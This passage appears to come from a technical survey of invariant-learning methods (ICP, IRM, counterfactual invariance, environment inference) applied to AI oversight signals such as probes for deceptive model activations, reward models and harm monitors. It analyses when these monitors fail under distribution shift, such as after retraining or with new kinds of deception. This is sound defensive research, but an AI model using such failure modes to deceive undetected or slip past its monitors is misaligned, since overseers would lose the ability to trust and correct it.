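Apart from testing errors, ICP outputs only parents of Y. Jiang and Veitch (2022) point out in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* that when Y causes all the features, Y has no parents among them, so a predictor restricted to parents is useless.

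Suppose that in every environment, a probe's readings are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 on honest steps and mean 2 on deceptive steps. The probe then has a high AUROC, 0.92, in every environment. If deception is equally common in all environments, Y has the same distribution in each, so ICP accepts the empty set and outputs nothing. If deception is more common in some environments, ICP rejects both the empty set and the probe, and again outputs nothing. It rejects the probe because the same reading implies a different probability of deception in different environments. For example, a reading of 1 is equally likely from honest and deceptive steps, so the probability that a step with that reading is deceptive is 50 percent where half the steps are deceptive and 1 percent where one step in a hundred is.

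IRM would keep the probe when the environments have equal base rates, because the average of Y given the reading is then the same in each, and would reject it when the base rates differ. When interventions in a few environments may have affected Y directly, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a set of features if it passes the invariance test with a few environments removed. This can keep a true cause from being rejected, but it can't help a probe whose inputs are all effects of Y.

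The natural requirement for such a probe is that P(signal | Y) be the same in every environment. A developer can check this by comparing the probe's readings across environments, first for deceptive examples and then for honest ones. If both distributions match, the detection rate, false alarm rate and AUROC carry over, and the developer can handle the base rate separately. The check needs labels from each environment, including some from deployment.

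The stable blanket, defined by Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, is a set of features that is useful when environments disturb some effects of Y but not others. Finding it from a known causal graph takes two steps. The first removes every direct effect of Y on which some environment acts, along with everything downstream of those effects. The second takes the smallest set of remaining features that makes the other remaining features uninformative about Y. Pfister and colleagues prove that the stable blanket consists of the parents of Y, the remaining direct effects of Y, and the other parents of those effects. Among the sets whose relation to Y is the same in all environments, it gives the lowest mean squared error.

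If no environment acts on the agent's error log, the software monitor may keep both the log and X₁. If environments act on every variable except Y, the stable blanket contains only the direct causes of Y, which ICP is designed to find. Like ICP, the method assumes that no environment acts on Y, so it does not cover arbitrary changes in the base rate.

Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, shows that when some variables are hidden, requiring that environments not intervene on Y is no longer enough. Further conditions are needed on the features linked to Y through hidden common causes, and some graphs have no stable set of features. Activations probably share many hidden causes with the state of interest, such as the topic and style of the conversation, so a developer cannot assume that a stable set exists.

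### Correcting for a new base rate

Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of deceptive steps and 5 percent of honest ones. On a test set where half the steps are deceptive, its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) is 94.7 percent. In a deployment where 1 percent of steps are deceptive, it flags 5.85 percent of all steps, and its precision is 15.4 percent.

A flag is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely on a deceptive step as on an honest one, in either setting. Multiplying 18 by the prior odds gives the odds that a flagged step is deceptive: 18 × 1 on the balanced set and 18 × 1/99 in deployment. For a probe that outputs a probability p after training with base rate π, the corrected probability p′ for a new base rate π′ satisfies

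p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

If the probe outputs 0.95 after training on balanced data, the odds of deception are 19 to 1. At a base rate of 1 percent, those odds fall to 19 to 99, or a probability of 16 percent. The probe would have to output 0.99 for deception to be as likely as honesty.

Schölkopf and colleagues derive this correction from the independence of mechanism and cause. It assumes that P(X | Y) is the same in both environments, and it requires the new base rate. When it is applied to a probe's output, p must also have been an accurate probability before the correction. P(X | Y) changes if deployment brings a new kind of deception. If the detector flags only 45 percent of it, the true precision is 8.3 percent, but the formula still gives 15.4 percent.

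The new base rate is usually unknown, but it can sometimes be estimated from unlabeled data. Schölkopf and colleagues note that the distribution of a cause can be recovered from that of its effect if different distributions of the cause always produce different distributions of the effect. This detector flags a share of steps equal to 0.90π′ + 0.05(1 − π′), so π′ = (share flagged − 0.05) / 0.85. If it flags 5.85 percent of steps, the estimate is 1 percent, which is correct.

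However, when deception is rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If honest work logs set off the detector 6 percent of the time instead of 5, it flags 6.84 percent of steps, and the estimated base rate is 2.2 percent, more than twice the true one. With a false alarm rate of 4 percent, the estimate is negative. To estimate a base rate near 1 percent this way, a developer needs to measure the false alarm rate on honest material from deployment to within a fraction of a percentage point.

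The correction is wrong for causal prediction when only the inputs have changed, even if harmful cases become as rare as in the anticausal example. Suppose annotators judge 95 percent of one kind of message to be harmful, and the classifier outputs 0.95 for those messages. If that kind of message becomes rare, harmful labels become rare too, but annotators still judge 95 percent of those messages to be harmful, so reducing the output to 0.16 would introduce an error.

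When a monitor has access to both causes and effects of the target, it may not need an explicit correction. von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, study causes X_C, a target Y and effects X_E, in environments that act only on the causes. One of their examples is a disease with risk factors and symptoms. The joint distribution in environment e is

P(X_C | e) · P(Y | X_C) · P(X_E | Y)

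Only the first factor depends on the environment, and it cancels out of P(Y | X_C, X_E). For an agent, X_C could record whether the task is impossible or the instructions reward a false report, and X_E could be the activations. If deception becomes more common because more tasks are impossible, a monitor that takes X_C as an input already accounts for this. The argument fails if the new environment also changes how deception appears in the activations, or if X_C omits the relevant pressure to deceive.

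### Counterfactual invariance

Even when P(X | Y) is stable for the relevant features, a probe may have learned something else from its training set, such as the presence of a persona. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this problem for a named attribute Z that should not affect the prediction. Let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. For a reward model, Z might be length or sycophantic phrasing, both examined in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026). A reward model that is invariant to length would give the same score to a response and to its counterfactual version at another length.

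Nobody observes the counterfactual version of a naturally occurring text, and *Beyond Reward Hacking* notes that it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into a counterfactual one of length 50. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for consequences of counterfactual invariance that can be checked in observational data. They write X⊥ for the part of the input that Z does not affect, and prove that a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on X⊥. The causal graph implies independence relations for X⊥, and every invariant predictor must satisfy them.

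These relations depend on how Y and Z became associated in the data. Under confounding, a hidden common cause influences both. In one example from Veitch and colleagues, book reviewers are more upbeat than clothing reviewers and also get more helpfulness votes. Under selection, the dataset includes only some combinations of Y and Z. For instance, it might include only films with at least 100 reviews, which leaves in most romantic comedies but only excellent horror films. Their Theorem 3.2 gives the following signatures.

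| Causal direction | Source of the association | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Y causes X | confounding or selection | f(X) independent of Z given Y |
| X causes Y | confounding without selection | f(X) independent of Z |
| X causes Y | selection without confounding, if the association is purely spurious | f(X) independent of Z given Y |

"Purely spurious" means that once Z and X⊥ are known, the rest of the input carries no further information about Y.

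The marginal signature (independence from Z) and the conditional one (independence from Z given Y) generally conflict. Suppose 80 percent of role-play answers with a persona are deceptive, and 20 percent of those without one are. Suppose also that a detector flags 90 percent of deceptive answers and 5 percent of honest ones, with or without a persona. This detector satisfies the conditional signature, but it violates the marginal one because it flags 73 percent of answers with a persona and 22 percent of those without. Training it to flag both groups equally often would penalize it for detecting deception.

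Veitch and colleagues encourage a signature during training by adding a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions. The marginal penalty is the distance between the distributions of the predictor's outputs at Z = 0 and at Z = 1. The conditional penalty computes that distance separately for examples with Y = 0 and examples with Y = 1, then adds the two. The training objective is the usual prediction loss plus the penalty multiplied by a weight λ that the developer chooses. *Beyond Reward Hacking* applies the same idea to reward models.

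Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, on Amazon reviews. In one anticausal dataset, they added suffixes to common words such as "the" so that the suffixes carried information about Z. Swapping the suffixes flipped 1.4 percent of predictions with the conditional penalty, which matches this causal structure, and 2.8 percent at best with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also reduced accuracy. In a more natural test, the model predicted whether a product was clothing, and Z was the review's sentiment. The marginal penalty made these predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than using no penalty did, so a developer who gets the causal direction wrong can make a classifier worse.

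Reward models fall under the causal rows of the table, but it isn't always clear which row applies. Difficult prompts might lead to both longer responses and harsher ratings, which is confounding. A developer might keep only the comparisons on which raters agreed, which can produce selection. The theorem gives no signature for a preference dataset with both confounding and selection.

### What the theorem guarantees under a shift

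Theorem 4.2 of Veitch and colleagues assumes that the training distribution and a new one follow the same causal graph and have the same P(Y). The distribution of the confounder, the selection rule, or both may differ. In the anticausal case, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest squared error or cross-entropy on the training distribution then also has the lowest on the new distribution, among all counterfactually invariant predictors.

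The proof uses Bayes' rule. The best predictor that uses only X⊥ outputs the average of Y given X⊥, which depends only on P(X⊥ | Y) and P(Y). Given Y, X⊥ does not depend on the confounder or the selection rule, so P(X⊥ | Y) is the same in both environments. P(Y) is the same by assumption.

If deception is far rarer in deployment than in training, P(Y) changes and the theorem does not apply as stated. However, the part of the proof about P(X⊥ | Y) doesn't require P(Y) to stay constant, so a developer could learn an invariant predictor and then apply the Bayes correction. Jiang and Veitch expect invariance to improve performance under such shifts even without the correction, because it removes features whose relation to Y varies.

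When X causes Y, the theorem also requires that the association be purely spurious and that the data have either selection without confounding or confounding without selection. With confounding, the effects of X⊥ and the confounder on Y must also be additive. Raters' choices don't fit this condition well, because in the Bradley–Terry formula the same change in the score difference shifts the probability of preferring a response a lot when the two responses are close, but only a little when one is clearly better.

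The best invariant predictor can have higher error than a predictor that isn't invariant. Veitch and colleagues give an example with a single feature that equals 1 only when Y and Z are both 1. A similar case would be a phrase that a model uses only when it is both deceptive and playing a persona. Seeing the phrase would prove deception in every environment, but a predictor that is invariant to the persona has to ignore it. They prove that the best invariant predictor also has the lowest worst-case error if, in addition, the association is purely spurious and each value of Z occurs with more than one value of Y. Length in reward modeling probably violates the first condition, since some long answers are better because they contain more detail.

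Unlike ICP, this approach works with data from one environment, but someone has to specify Z and label it, or find a proxy for it. Jiang and Veitch drop that requirement by using several environments. They learn an invariant score g(X) and a second representation h(X) for the unstable information, and require the two to be independent given Y. The log odds in environment e are g(X) + Mᵉh(X), where only the linear map Mᵉ differs between environments. In a new environment, a developer could use g alone at first, then estimate Mᵉ after labeling a few examples there.

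### Why passing the test is not enough

Satisfying the signature is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, because the signature constrains only the distribution of scores, not how the score of each individual input changes. For example, a reward model might score the long version of a response 1 and the short version 0 for half of all responses, and do the reverse for the other half. If the two halves do not differ in quality, long and short responses have the same distribution of scores at each level of quality, so the model satisfies both signatures. But changing the length of any single response flips its score, so the model is not invariant.

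Veitch and colleagues also point out that independence in the data does not prove that Z has no effect on the score, because the training set may lack some values of Z, or a variable missing from the graph may influence both Z and X. A reward model trained on responses of 100 to 500 words could satisfy the independence condition and still favor responses of 2,000 words. Veitch and colleagues call this a fundamental limit of observational data. In their experiments, though, training penalties that matched the causal structure did reduce sensitivity to altered inputs.

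The alternative is to write counterfactual inputs and measure directly how the output changes. *DynaCF* (2026) does this for reward models. It keeps the rejected response in a pair fixed and rewrites the preferred one to neutralize its formatting, verbosity, tone or stock phrases while preserving the content. The sensitivity score is the average change in the reward margin, plus a penalty for each rewrite that reverses the preference. This would expose the reward model whose preference flips with length. But the method depends on rewrites that change nothing else, and when *DynaCF* finds no valid rewrite for a pair, it sets the sensitivity to zero, the same value a perfectly stable pair gets.

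### Oversight signals by causal direction

The following table is inferred from the theory, not from measured results. It assumes that the labels arose as the first column describes. Where the target causes the inputs, a change in the base rate also makes the predicted probabilities wrong until someone corrects them.

| Signal and source of labels | Causal direction | What should stay stable | Shift that breaks it |
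|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model; raters compare finished responses | text → label | P(label given text) | new raters or instructions; responses unlike the training text leave the relation intact but make the fitted model unreliable |
| Text classifier; annotators label real messages | text → label | P(label given text) | a new definition of harm; unfamiliar messages, as for reward models |
| Text classifier; writers produce attacks to order | label → text | P(text given label) | new methods of attack |
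| Probe; the experimenter knows the model's hidden state | state → activations | P(activations given state) | retraining of the monitored model; a new kind of deception |
| Probe; a grader labels the finished answers | activations → text → label | P(label given activations) | a different grader; retraining that changes how activations lead to text |
| Monitor that reads both the agent's circumstances and its activations | circumstances → deception → activations | P(deception given circumstances) and P(activations given deception) | retraining that gives the model new reasons to deceive or new ways of doing so |
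| Harm monitor based on the size of an agent's changes | changes → harm | P(harm given changes) | an update after which the same changes do more damage |

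## Proofs that invariance methods can fail, and what they need from environments

Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues gives a sufficient number of environments for IRM to find an invariant linear predictor. It does not cover what happens with fewer, which is the usual situation for a developer with labeled deception data from three or four sources. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes that case for classification.

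### Fewer environments than varying features

In their model, an environment e produces data as follows:

y = 1 with probability η, otherwise −1
z_c = y·μ_c + normal noise with variance σ_c²
z_e = y·μ_e + normal noise with variance σ_e²
x = f(z_c, z_e)

Here y is the label. The invariant features z_c have the same relation to y in every environment, while the means and variances of the d_e environmental features z_e depend on the environment. The function f combines z_c and z_e into x without losing information, and the developer observes only x, y and the environment e. The ideal predictor recovers z_c from x and ignores z_e.

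When f is linear, the result depends on whether the number of training environments, E, exceeds d_e. If E > d_e, then apart from degenerate cases, every nonzero linear predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint uses only invariant features. If E ≤ d_e and the environmental means are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features, and has lower error than the ideal predictor. IRM selects the predictor with the lowest error among those that satisfy its constraint, so in this case it does not select the ideal one.

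For example, a probe might have one invariant feature, with mean 1 on deceptive answers and −1 on honest ones, and two environmental features, theatrical tone and talk of secrets. On deceptive answers, the environmental features have means 3 and 1 in one role-play dataset and 1 and 3 in another, with the signs reversed on honest answers. All noise has variance 1, and half the answers are deceptive. Each environmental feature's relation to the label changes between datasets, but in both datasets their sum has mean 4 on deceptive answers and −4 on honest ones, with variance 2. The log odds of deception given a sum of s are therefore 4s in both datasets, so the sum satisfies the IRM constraint.

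The invariant feature alone classifies 84 percent of answers correctly, the sum alone 99.8 percent, and the two together 99.9 percent. In work logs where the environmental means are −3 and −1 on deceptive steps, the combined predictor is right about 1 percent of the time. A third dataset with means 2 and 1 would have exposed the problem, because its log odds would be 3s. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several variants of IRM, including the penalty on differences between the environments' errors. In this example, the sum has the same error in both datasets, so that penalty is zero and doesn't rule out the sum either.

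This condition is less demanding than the one in Theorem 9, which required 8,192 environments for a linear probe. If only 50 features depended on the environment, the minimum number of environments needed under the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues would be 51. But nobody knows how many such features a language model's activations contain.

### Invariance that holds only near the training data

Reward models and text classifiers are nonlinear, and Rosenfeld and colleagues found a different problem in the nonlinear case. They draw balls around the means of each training environment's environmental features, large enough to hold nearly all of its data. They then construct a predictor that matches the ideal invariant predictor inside the balls and the one ERM would learn outside them.

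In high dimensions, normally distributed data lie at a predictable distance from their mean, so very few examples fall outside the balls. With noise of variance 1, the share outside is at most exp(−d_e · min(k − 1, (k − 1)²)/8), where d_e is the number of environmental features and k > 1 sets the size of the balls. For d_e = 1,000 and k = 1.5, this bound is about 3 in 100 trillion. The IRMv1 penalty is then almost zero, and no realistic training set would contain an example that distinguishes this predictor from the ideal one.

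If an environment's mean is far enough from all the training means, almost all of its data fall outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the relation between the environmental features and the label has also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97 percent of the time. Training environments that covered the whole range would prevent this, but Rosenfeld and colleagues note that we could then expect ERM to do just as well.

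The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and nearly satisfies the objective, but not that training would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap. Role-play and work logs may well overlap that little. A low invariance penalty on a nonlinear signal is therefore weak evidence that the signal is reliable on inputs far from the training data, the kind that a heavily tuned policy produces.

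### Two bits that defeat IRMv1

The failures above affect IRM even when a developer solves its optimization problem exactly. Kamath and colleagues found another failure, which arises because IRMv1 simplifies IRM by replacing the choice among all possible classifiers with a single multiplier.

In their example, Y, X₁ and X₂ each equal 1 or −1. X₁ differs from Y in 10 percent of cases in every environment. X₂ differs from Y in a share β of cases, independently of whether X₁ does, and β varies between environments. The two training environments have β = 0.2 and β = 0.25. X₁ might record whether an agent's report contradicts its log, and X₂ whether the report contains a certain evasive phrase. X₁ is both invariant and more accurate than X₂, so the problem looks easy.

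By symmetry, two numbers describe each predictor of interest: its output a when X₁ and X₂ are both 1, and its output b when X₁ is 1 and X₂ is −1. The outputs for the opposite inputs are −a and −b. For squared error, the slope in the IRMv1 penalty is zero when the average squared output equals the average product of output and label:

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1)

Both sides are linear in β, so if the equation holds at two values of β, it holds at all of them, and more environments of this kind add no constraints. The equation has four solutions. In two of them, a and b are equal, either both 0 or both 0.8, and these solutions ignore X₂ as intended. In the other two, a + b = 1.25, with a and b about 0.96 and 0.29 in either order, and these solutions depend on X₂.

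The table compares the predictors using half the squared error. The third row is the solution that IRMv1 approaches as its penalty weight λ grows.

| Predictor | a | b | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

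Full IRM rejects the third predictor because the average of Y at a given output varies with β. When the output is 0.96, the average of Y is 0.95 at β = 0.2, 0.93 at β = 0.25, and 0 at β = 0.9. IRMv1 accepts the predictor because errors at one output cancel errors at the other. With these two training environments, increasing the invariance penalty weight λ moves the solution from ERM toward this predictor, so the solution relies more on X₂ and becomes less invariant.

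For every input, the first three predictors in the table give outputs with the same sign as each other, so they make the same decisions at a threshold of zero and differ only in confidence. But a monitor that raises an alarm above 0.5 would catch 90 percent of positive cases at β = 0.9 with the full IRM predictor and only 9 percent with ERM or IRMv1, a failure that accuracy at a single threshold can hide.

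IRMv1 does not always fail in this way. When X₁ is wrong in 25 percent of cases and the training environments have β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, it finds the right predictor, as Arjovsky and colleagues intended. Finite data cause another problem. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the exact version of the constraint works and changed their error rates by at most half a percentage point, about as much as sampling might. After that change, the only solution was to predict zero. So in practice λ must stay finite, and they know of no principled way to choose it.

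### When ordinary training is enough

Whether these problems matter depends on whether ERM would have failed in the first place. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods under different kinds of shift.

Under covariate shift, where only the distribution of inputs changes, ERM and IRM converge to the same predictor. When the set of candidate models is large, they also need similar amounts of data, so neither has a clear advantage. The result assumes that the candidates include the true relation and that the inputs in every environment cover the whole input space.

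A reward model trained on raters' judgments fits this case if no hidden factor influences both the text and the rating. IRM then has no spurious relation to remove. Tuning still breaks the coverage assumption, and an invariance penalty can't replace raters' judgments of the new text.

The comparison changes when some features are effects of the target or share a hidden cause with it. In the linear model of Ahuja and colleagues, ERM keeps using such features even with unlimited data, while IRM approaches the ideal weights if the environments vary enough. The number of samples sufficient to bring the squared distance from those weights below a tolerance τ grows as 1/τ², so 16 times as much data is enough to halve the guaranteed distance. If the target is a polynomial of degree p in the hidden causes, the number of environments must grow as nᵖ, where n is the dimension of the input. For a quadratic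 relation and 100 inputs, that is on the order of 10,000 environments.

Probes for deceptive intent fall under this second case because their inputs are effects of the target. IRM can therefore help most in settings where its requirements for environments are hardest to meet.

### Repairs and computational limits

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure of IRMv1 to the form of its constraint. For squared error, the constraint requires that within each environment, the average of output times label equals the average squared output. Both averages can change between environments, so the constraint doesn't tie the environments to each other.

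An alternative method reverses the condition by requiring the average output at each label, rather than the average label at each output, to be the same across environments. The practical version requires only the average of output times label to be equal across environments. In the two-bit example, that average is a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1), which is the same at two values of β only if a = b. This eliminates the two unwanted solutions, and the lowest error among the rest is at 0.8. Because the constraint is linear in the outputs, this problem also has a single optimum, whereas IRMv1 training on such problems can reach different solutions depending on where it starts.

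For linear predictors, Huh and Baidya prove that their method removes all spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features and the environments are in general position. They drop the assumptions of normal noise and binary labels, but their method needs as many environments as before. In the example with theatrical tone and talk of secrets, it too accepts the sum of the two features, because the sum's mean at each label is the same in both datasets.

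Their condition resembles requiring P(signal | Y) to stay the same, which suits a probe. However, the practical version averages over labels, so it assumes the base rate is equal in all environments. A developer can meet this assumption by reweighting each environment's examples to the same share of positives. The method also needs the environments' inputs to overlap substantially. On two image collections without such overlap, neither the method nor IRMv1 improved much on ERM.

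Other limits concern computation. Gu and colleagues show that their NP-hardness result holds even when the environments determine a unique best answer and every set of variables that isn't invariant gives clearly different predictions in different environments. The result also holds under ICP's stronger definition of invariance.

Choosing the best small set of features is also hard in ordinary regression, but penalizing large coefficients gives good predictions with little computation. Gu and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, invariance has no general shortcut of this kind, and the error of any efficient algorithm can fall arbitrarily slowly as data accumulate. The obstacle is computational, because an exhaustive search can reach the same statistical rate as ordinary regression once the environments identify the answer.

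Their own method relaxes the problem. It minimizes

average error + γ · Σⱼ wⱼ|βⱼ|

where βⱼ is the coefficient of feature j and wⱼ is an upper bound on how much predictions vary across environments when that feature is included. At γ = 0 this is ERM. With a large γ it recovers the invariant solution if the features have a suitable simple structure, and values in between trade accuracy for stability. A second setting limits the computation spent on the weights. The method works on named features, so a developer could apply it to a few dozen interpretable measurements from a log more readily than to raw activations.

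### What the assumptions ask of someone collecting oversight data

All these guarantees assume that no environment changes how the target arises or, for a probe, how it appears in the invariant features. A developer who combines several deception datasets has to make sure that "deceptive" means the same thing in each. If one dataset labels every answer given under an instruction to lie as deceptive, and another uses a grader's judgment of each answer, the two datasets have different targets. Having one team relabel a sample from every dataset would reveal this. With labels from each environment, the developer can also test whether the relation between signal and target is constant across those environments, but not whether it holds in deployment.

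The environments must also differ enough, in ways that disturb the spurious features. Using the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, a developer can check this roughly by subtracting the average activations on honest examples from those on deceptive examples, separately for each source. If each new source gives a difference that is not a linear combination of the earlier ones, there may still be more environmental features than environments. If new sources give only combinations of earlier differences, that is reassuring only about the kinds of variation the developer has collected.

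Even ERM can be nearly invariant if a non-causal feature is unreliable enough during training. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) studies a cause, a target and an effect, as in the software monitor. If the noise in the harm has variance 1 and the noise in the error log has an average variance of c across environments, pooled regression gives the log a weight of 1/(1 + c). The paper's two simulated datasets have average variances of 2 and 15.5, giving weights of 0.33 and 0.06. The weight depends on the average noise in the log, so a single environment with c = 15.5 would give the same weight. The paper also states general theorems about larger shifts, but they cannot hold as written because they place an upper limit on the error of any estimator, even one that ignores its data. Still, corrupting a suspect feature in the training data can be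 a simple alternative to an invariance penalty if the developer knows which feature to corrupt.

Deployment has to belong to the same family of environments as the training data. Kamath and colleagues construct a family that varies continuously with a parameter between 0 and 1, in which observing every environment below 1/4 still doesn't reveal which predictors are invariant in the rest of the family. If the probabilities are instead analytic functions of the parameter, their values on any interval determine them everywhere. Almost any two environments are then enough for full IRM, provided that inputs and labels take finitely many values. Nobody has a reason to think that a change from one model version to the next is analytic in this sense.

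The choice of family also determines whether an invariant predictor is optimal. *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) proves that a predictor built on an invariant feature has the lowest worst-case error if, for every environment in the family, the family also contains a modified version where the rest of the input adds no information about the target. In the paper's example, a photographer can rephotograph any dog in a studio with an empty background. If the family contained only animals in their natural habitats, the background would always help, so ignoring it would not be optimal. The animal's appearance would no longer have a stable relation to the label if the family contained pictures taken in total darkness.

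The developer of a monitor likewise has to judge, from knowledge of the system, whether deployment could include agents whose logs carry no information about harm. Leaving out one source at a time during training gives partial evidence. Comparing unlabeled deployment inputs with the training inputs can reveal a large difference, but similar inputs can still have a different relation to the target.

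The effect of a hidden confounder depends on which feature it links to the target. If it links the target to a spurious feature, ERM is biased, but Ahuja and colleagues show that IRM can remove the feature. If it links the target to the feature that should be invariant, and the confounder's distribution varies across environments, there may be no invariant predictor.

In the software monitor, fragile systems might need larger changes and also suffer more harm from a change of any size. Let fragility have variance h, let X₁ equal fragility plus independent noise with variance 1, and let harm equal X₁ plus fragility plus independent noise. The regression weight on X₁ is then 1 + h/(h + 1), which is 1.5 for h = 1 and 1.8 for h = 4. A developer should record whatever might affect both X₁ and harm, such as the difficulty of the task, the age of the system, or the user who gave the instructions.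 An invariance test can detect the changing weight if the confounder varies among the labeled environments, but no test on the training data will detect a change that happens only in deployment.

### Finding the groups when nobody recorded them

Finally, ICP and IRM assume that each example's environment is known. Oversight datasets often combine material from many sources without recording the source of each example. *Environment inference* tries to recover the groups from the pooled data. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) presents a method called EIIL, which first trains an ordinary model. It then searches for the division of the data that most strongly violates invariance for that model, and runs an invariant learning method on the resulting groups. If the ordinary model relies on the spurious feature, the division should separate examples where this feature predicts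 the correct label from those where it doesn't.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that inputs and labels alone are not enough to identify the invariant feature. Their example again has a binary label and two binary features. In the first version, X₁ matches the label 75 percent of the time in both environments, while X₂ matches it 80 percent of the time in one and 90 percent in the other. In the second version, X₂ matches it 85 percent of the time in both, while X₁ matches it 80 percent of the time in one and 70 percent in the other. Pooling two equally large environments gives the same distribution in both versions, but the invariant feature is X₁ in the first and X₂ in the second. Any algorithm that receives only the pooled data must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong for at least one. Their general theorem extends this to other distributions.

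They confirmed this with images of colored digits. When shape was the invariant feature, EIIL reached 67.2 percent accuracy on a shifted test set, about the same as IRM with the true groups (66.4 percent). When color was the invariant feature, EIIL still used shape and fell to 17.8 percent, while IRM reached 84.7 percent. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) describes the same ambiguity for graph data. Suppose one part of a graph mispredicts the label 20 percent of the time in both environments, and another part mispredicts it 10 percent of the time in one environment and 30 percent in the other. After pooling, both parts mispredict it 20 percent of the time, and swapping them leaves the pooled data unchanged.

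Additional information can resolve the ambiguity. Lin and colleagues use a recorded variable, such as time, location or other metadata, to look for groups. They prove that their method finds the invariant features under two main conditions and fails if either is violated. The first is that the variable carries no further information about the label once the invariant features are known. The second is that, for every spurious feature, some grouping based on the variable makes the feature's relation to the label differ between groups.

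In a simulation where the spurious relation changed halfway through, grouping by time gave a worst-case accuracy of 85.4 percent. IRM with the true groups reached 85.5 percent, ERM 57.3 percent and EIIL 16.8 percent. In a test on satellite data, location worked better than climate as the grouping variable. Climate helps predict land cover type, so it violates the first condition.

For oversight data, suitable variables include the date, the prompt template, the software version and the source of the task, provided that they don't affect the target directly. A severity rating or a record of whether someone investigated the case would be unsuitable, because both probably depend on the target. A developer can test whether a variable affects the target directly only with respect to features already believed to be invariant, so choosing variables requires knowing how the data arose.

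A newer method needs only the order in which the data arrived. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) trains a representation that makes a sequence of examples look as if they all came from one distribution. The "deception" is hiding shifts from a statistical detector, not lying by a model. The detector measures how far each new representation is from its nearest neighbor in the sequence and ranks this distance among the others so far. A betting rule starts with one unit of capital and bets that the ranks are unevenly distributed. Without a shift, they are evenly distributed, and the capital has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on this capital.

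This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the order of the data is extra information of the kind that Lin and colleagues require. The method also covers gradual change, which may have no natural groups. In one test, the error rate of a spurious feature drifted from 0 to 30 percent during training and was 90 percent afterward. The learned classifier came close to 75 percent accuracy, the maximum possible without that feature. On colored digits with one abrupt change, the method performed about as well as IRM with the true groups.

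The version suited to a probe compares only examples with the same label, as the conditional penalty of Veitch and colleagues does. Majumdar also describes three ways the method can fail. The training data may not vary in the way that later data does, as when a robot practices with blue and green tables and then meets a red one. The detector may be too weak to notice a shift that matters. Finally, an invariant prediction rule may exist even though no representation hides the shift. The experiments used toy data (colored digits and a simulated robot), and Majumdar offers only a preliminary sketch of a theory.

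## Benchmark comparisons of invariant and ordinary classifiers

Researchers often test invariance methods on colored digits because they can control exactly how the spurious feature changes. Arjovsky and colleagues built the standard version, Colored MNIST, from MNIST's grayscale images of handwritten digits.

### Colored MNIST

They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and flipped 25 percent of the labels at random. They then colored each image red or green to match its final label, except in a fixed share of cases. This share, the color flip rate, is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. Digit shape therefore predicts the label with 75 percent accuracy in every environment, while color predicts it with 80 and 90 percent accuracy in the training environments and 10 percent in the test environment.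 The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Ideal invariant classifier | 75 | 75 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM relied mainly on color and did much worse than guessing in the test environment. IRM's accuracy was 17 points lower than ERM's in training but 50 points higher in the test environment, within about 6 points of a classifier that never saw color.

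Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 at each level of the classifier's output. The curves for the three environments were closer together for IRM than for ERM, but they still differed at the extremes, which the researchers attribute to the small number of images there. A monitor that raises an alarm only at very high scores depends on the upper extreme of the curve.

IRM's advantage depends on the test flip rate. A classifier that uses only color has an accuracy of 1 minus the flip rate, so it beats even the ideal invariant classifier whenever the flip rate is below 0.25. At 0.15, the average training flip rate, it would be right 85 percent of the time.

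Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, built a variant in which the digit label has no causal parent and influences both the color and the image. They ran the original IRM code on two digits, with two colors for each. One test used four environments, each with a fixed color per digit. The other used two environments that mixed each digit's colors in the ratios 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ERM in either test, while a classifier trained on grayscale images worked perfectly.

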